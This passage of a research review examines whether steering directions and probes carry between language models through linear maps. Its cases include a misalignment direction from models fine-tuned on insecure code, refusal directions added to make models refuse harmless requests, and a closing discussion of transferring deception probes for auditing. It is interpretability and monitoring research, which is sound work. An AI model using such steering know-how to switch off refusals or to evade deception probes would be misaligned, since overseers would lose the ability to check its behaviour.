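Syed then fitted linear maps between the models on the same 115 prompts. Six of the twelve mapped directions lowered the count. To compare such effects across models, researchers divide each by the effect of the target's own direction:

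recovery = (E_carried − E_none) / (E_native − E_none)

E is the behavior measured under the carried direction, under no intervention, or under the target's native direction. A recovery of 0 means the carried direction had no effect, and 1 (or 100%) means it worked as well as the native one. The recoveries in the table are calculated from Syed's counts.

| Source and target | Change in count | Target's own direction | Recovery | Controls with at least half the effect |
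|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | −43 | −38 | 113% | random, wrong layer or source |
| Qwen to Llama | −46 | −51 | 90% | all three |
| Qwen to Ministral | −25 | −38 | 66% | random, orthogonal |
| Gemma to Ministral | −20 | −38 | 53% | all three |
| Gemma to Llama | −23 | −51 | 45% | all three |
| Ministral to Llama | −13 | −51 | 25% | all three |

Gemma's direction had higher recovery in Qwen than Qwen's own direction did. But in all six cases, at least one control direction had half the effect or more, so the effect isn't specific to the direction Syed carried over.

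The length of the mapped directions probably explains much of this. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions had almost no effect when they were as long as the model's own misalignment direction, but had large effects when they were as long as the mapped ones. The mapped directions were therefore probably long enough to disrupt the model whichever way they pointed. The measure also can't distinguish correction from disruption very well, because anything that stops a model from writing code lowers the count.

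The smallest effect may also be partly noise. Without steering, the count for the fine-tuned Llama model varied between 72 and 83 from run to run, so a drop of 13 is not much larger than that variation.

Syed also fine-tuned Qwen on secure code as a control and found no shift in its activations, with a separation of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0. Syed takes this as evidence that the misalignment direction reflects the insecure content. But almost any fine-tuning should move the activations a little, so a result of exactly zero could also mean that the fine-tuned weights weren't active in that run.

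### Choosing the controls

Steering with a random direction of the same length as the real one shows what any push of that size would do. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to the real one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes this point for a model with 2,048 dimensions, where the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.02. An exactly orthogonal control therefore tells us little more than a random one.

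Sending a random source direction through the same map is a stricter control than using a random direction in the target model. A map fitted on real activations mostly produces directions along which the target's activations vary, and the target may be more sensitive to those than to a random direction. If the mapped random direction has no effect, the map alone can't explain the effect of the real one.

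Recovery is also informative only when the native effect is large, because it divides by that effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal with 20 ordered pairs of models. Carried directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases, the targets' own directions in 68.0%, and the baseline in 65.7%. With that baseline as E_none, recovery is 230%, but the native effect is only 2.3 points and the advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

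### Refusal, correctness and sentiment across 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each target model, they scaled the carried, native and control directions to the same length. They excluded targets whose native direction had little effect.

Their refusal direction was the average activation for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and they counted how many of 64 such requests it refused. Inducing refusal is a more specific test than suppressing code, since a disrupted model is unlikely to produce a polite refusal by accident. Ten models qualified as targets, which left 100 pairs.

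Armstrong and colleagues also carried over two directions used to read activations rather than change behavior. The first, a correctness direction, came from 50 labeled questions and pointed from the wrong answers toward the right one. They used it to choose among candidate answers to science questions (the ARC benchmark) and to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The second, a sentiment probe, separated positive from negative film reviews.

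The main variable was the text used to fit the map. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. A second map also used unlabeled prompts relevant to the direction, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. The table gives recovery for refusal and correctness. For sentiment it gives accuracy, on which the target models' own probes scored 89.5%.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
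|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| *Control:* random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| *Control:* random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

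Negative values mean that using the direction to choose answers was less accurate than using the model's own probabilities. The controls leave little doubt that the transfer was specific. For example, Llama 3.1 70B refused to name three jobs related to computer programming when steered with its own direction. A direction transferred from Qwen2.5-7B through the general map left the answer unchanged, but the same direction transferred through the map with task prompts produced a refusal.

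For refusal, 32 task prompts (16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions) were enough. Recovery also averaged 102%, and 97% of the 500 runs reached at least 80%. Model family made no difference once the map included task prompts. Size made little difference for refusal. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter one. For ARC, however, the two smallest source models did much worse than the others with some targets.

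The 102% figure applies to one steering strength per target, the lowest at which the target's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless requests. Over the whole range of strengths, measured for one seed, the carried directions recovered 95% with task prompts and 67% without them.

### Coverage

A map can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which its training texts differ. Arithmetic problems hardly differ in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them has almost no information about where a refusal direction should go. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Let X hold the source's centered activations on the map's training texts, and let δ be the source's direction. The maps come from ridge regression, which keeps the map's weights small through a penalty λ. The coverage score is

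c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

S multiplies the part of δ along each principal direction of the training data by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared positions of the training texts along that direction. That part of δ is mostly preserved if the texts vary a lot along the direction, and removed if they don't vary along it at all.

Suppose a source has two dimensions, topic and harm, and the target is identical to it, so the ideal map would change nothing. If a thousand ordinary questions have a variance of 1 in topic and 0.001 in harm, the s values are 1,000 and 1. With λ = 9, the map keeps 99% of the topic coordinate and 10% of the harm coordinate, so a refusal direction of (3, 4) becomes (2.97, 0.40). The mapped direction points almost entirely along topic, 45° from the correct direction, and its coverage is 3.0/5, or 0.60.

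If we add 16 harmful prompts at +2 on the harm axis and 16 harmless prompts at −2, all with an average topic, the s value for harm rises by 32 × 4 = 128. The map then keeps 129/138, or 93%, of the harm coordinate. The carried direction is (2.97, 3.74), which is less than 2° off, and its coverage is 0.96.

The first map fit very well by the usual standard, explaining 99.9% of the variance in the target's activations on ordinary questions, because nearly all of that variance came from differences in topic. Average fit weights directions by their variance, much as CKA does, so a map can score highly and still lose the direction a researcher wants to carry over.

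Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly on the texts involved, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and grows if the true correspondence shrinks this direction more than others. In the best case, κ = 1, the average coverage of 0.88 for refusal under the general map allows an error of up to 28°. The average of 0.995 with all the task prompts allows at most 6°.

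Recovery followed coverage closely across maps fitted on different texts. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage did not predict which pairs of models would have higher recovery under the same map (the rank correlation was −0.05 for refusal under the general map). This makes sense because coverage depends almost entirely on the source and can't show whether the target has anything that corresponds to the source's direction.

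Training text on the same topic isn't enough for coverage, either. The general map recovered only 16% of the benefit on ARC, even though its training text included 600 ARC questions. Those questions came without answers, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

Poor coverage might also explain some of Syed's results. The misalignment direction is the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. If the maps were fitted on only one version of each model, their training data didn't contain that difference. No one has computed the coverage of those maps, so this is a guess.

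### Probes transfer more evenly than steering

Sadeghi and Becker carried both steering directions and probes between three models, using maps fitted on neutral text. The carried steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, while the carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target's own probes. Steering recovered less than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

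Probes and steering directions have to pass through the maps differently. A steering direction is a movement in the source's space, so it goes through the map from source to target. A probe scores activations, and to give the same scores in the target, it has to go through the transpose of the map from target to source. Suppose the target is the same as the source except that its first coordinate is twice as large. The movement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1), or it would count the first coordinate twice as heavily. In every transfer into Gemma, probes mapped with the steering rule kept only between −10% and 17% of their advantage over chance.

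Probes carried over better than steering directions in 11 of 12 comparisons by AUC, but this gap is less certain than that count implies. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation with d′ instead, probes did better in only 9 of the 12. By the criteria they had fixed in advance, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, probes carried over between models kept 89–96%, while steering directions kept 30–79%.

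Poor coverage may explain some of the steering loss. The maps explained at most 47% of the variance in the target's activations on the texts about truth and sentiment, compared with 48–70% on new neutral text. Armstrong and colleagues closed a similar gap for refusal by adding task prompts. Repeating that experiment for truth and sentiment would help show whether the models differ more in how they use a concept than in how they represent it.

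Even within one model, the best probe may be a poor steering direction. For truthfulness, steering with each model's best probe changed answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the class averages, with the same side effects on neutral text. An auditor who transfers a probe to a new model therefore shouldn't assume that it can also correct the model's behavior.

### Which features transfer

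Transfer should be easiest between models of the same family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a linear map plus a shift connects any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They used a direction from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to steer a 9-billion-parameter one toward the subject of dogs. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that a shared tokenizer isn't necessary, at least for directions as simple as refusal.

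Even within a model family, how well steering directions carry over depends on the feature. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took directions that switch a model's answers from English to another European language and mapped them from one Gemma 2 model to another. The mapped directions worked about as well as the target model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages, which would make sense if the internet text used to train the map contained little of the rarer ones.

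Chen and colleagues also compared the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had a language model rewrite sentences such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" with the same structure but different content, such as "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified features that were active on all versions as structural, such as one that responds to the last comma of a list, and all other features as semantic.

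One comparison of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the next token's score, then correlated this product between the two models. Structural features transferred more consistently, while semantic features had a larger share of both the best and the worst results.

Safety-relevant features such as deception would presumably count as semantic, so good average transfer is weak evidence that any one of them transfers well. But frequency could explain part of the difference between structural and semantic features. A feature that is active on every version of a sentence is probably common, so the map is fitted to more examples of it. Researchers could test this by comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often.

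In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether directions for individual words carry over between language-model families. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry directions for 300 others from one model to the other. They checked how each carried direction changed the likelihood of 2,499 other words. A direction for "dog", for instance, should raise the likelihood of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

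In late layers, the side effects of the transferred direction had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the target model's own direction. Shuffling the words before fitting reduced the correlation to about zero. Matching side effects is a more demanding test than recovery, because a direction can produce the intended behavior and still have the wrong side effects.

Much of the agreement in late layers could come from the vectors that each model uses to score words at its output. A map fitted on those vectors alone reached 0.68. At 20–33% of the network's depth, it reached only 0.44–0.48, while maps that accounted for the intervening layers reached about 0.85.

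Transfer was much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. Transferred steering directions had a clear effect whether they came from a language model or an image classifier, but only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own directions. About two-thirds of the gain in the image classifiers also went to related classes.

### What successful transfer shows

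The transfer of refusal directions supports a narrower claim than Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal mechanism itself corresponds across models. To build a refusal direction, the source model only needs to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, even if it never refuses. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, so they excluded it as a target but kept it as a source. When the map included all the task prompts, every one of the 500 runs recovered at least 67%, including those that used Mistral-7B.

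Fitting the map on task prompts also makes success easier, because the map learns to send the source's contrast between harmful and harmless instructions to the target's. Even a table of word counts might work as a source, since harmful and harmless instructions tend to use different words. A useful control would use static word embeddings or an untrained network as the source. If that control also recovered nearly 100%, the result would show only that the target's own contrast controls refusal. The 54% recovered by the general map is better evidence of a correspondence that extends beyond the training prompts.

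A direction taken from one model can also steer another model without resembling that model's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment direction, but still had about 70% of its steering effect.

Researchers who join networks with a map trained on task performance have had the same problem. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that when similarity is measured with such maps, a layer can score as more similar to other layers than to itself, because the maps learn to produce activations that the receiving network does not normally have. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that these maps can also exploit irregularities in how a network makes decisions. Armstrong and colleagues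 avoided this by fitting their maps to activations instead of behavior.

Transfer also doesn't imply that the models are similar overall. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, a map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that domain, but in the other eight domains its predictions were usually worse than the domain's average activation. At the middle layer, CKA between models averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairings. CKA doesn't depend on the map, but refusal recovery ranged from 2% to 102% depending on the texts used to fit the map. Successful transfer therefore shows that two models correspond linearly along the steering direction, on the kind of text used to fit the map.

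How much labeling an auditor saves by carrying a direction over depends on the property. A refusal direction built in the target model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the one carried over, so carrying it over saved no labeling. A sentiment probe carried over with ten unlabeled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labeled reviews.

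Deception is a harder case because the same question may lead one model to lie and the other to tell the truth. Fitting the map to their activations on that question would match lying in one model with honesty in the other. Giving both models the same finished transcript would avoid the mismatch, but the map would then relate how the models represent reading a lie, which may differ from how they represent telling one.
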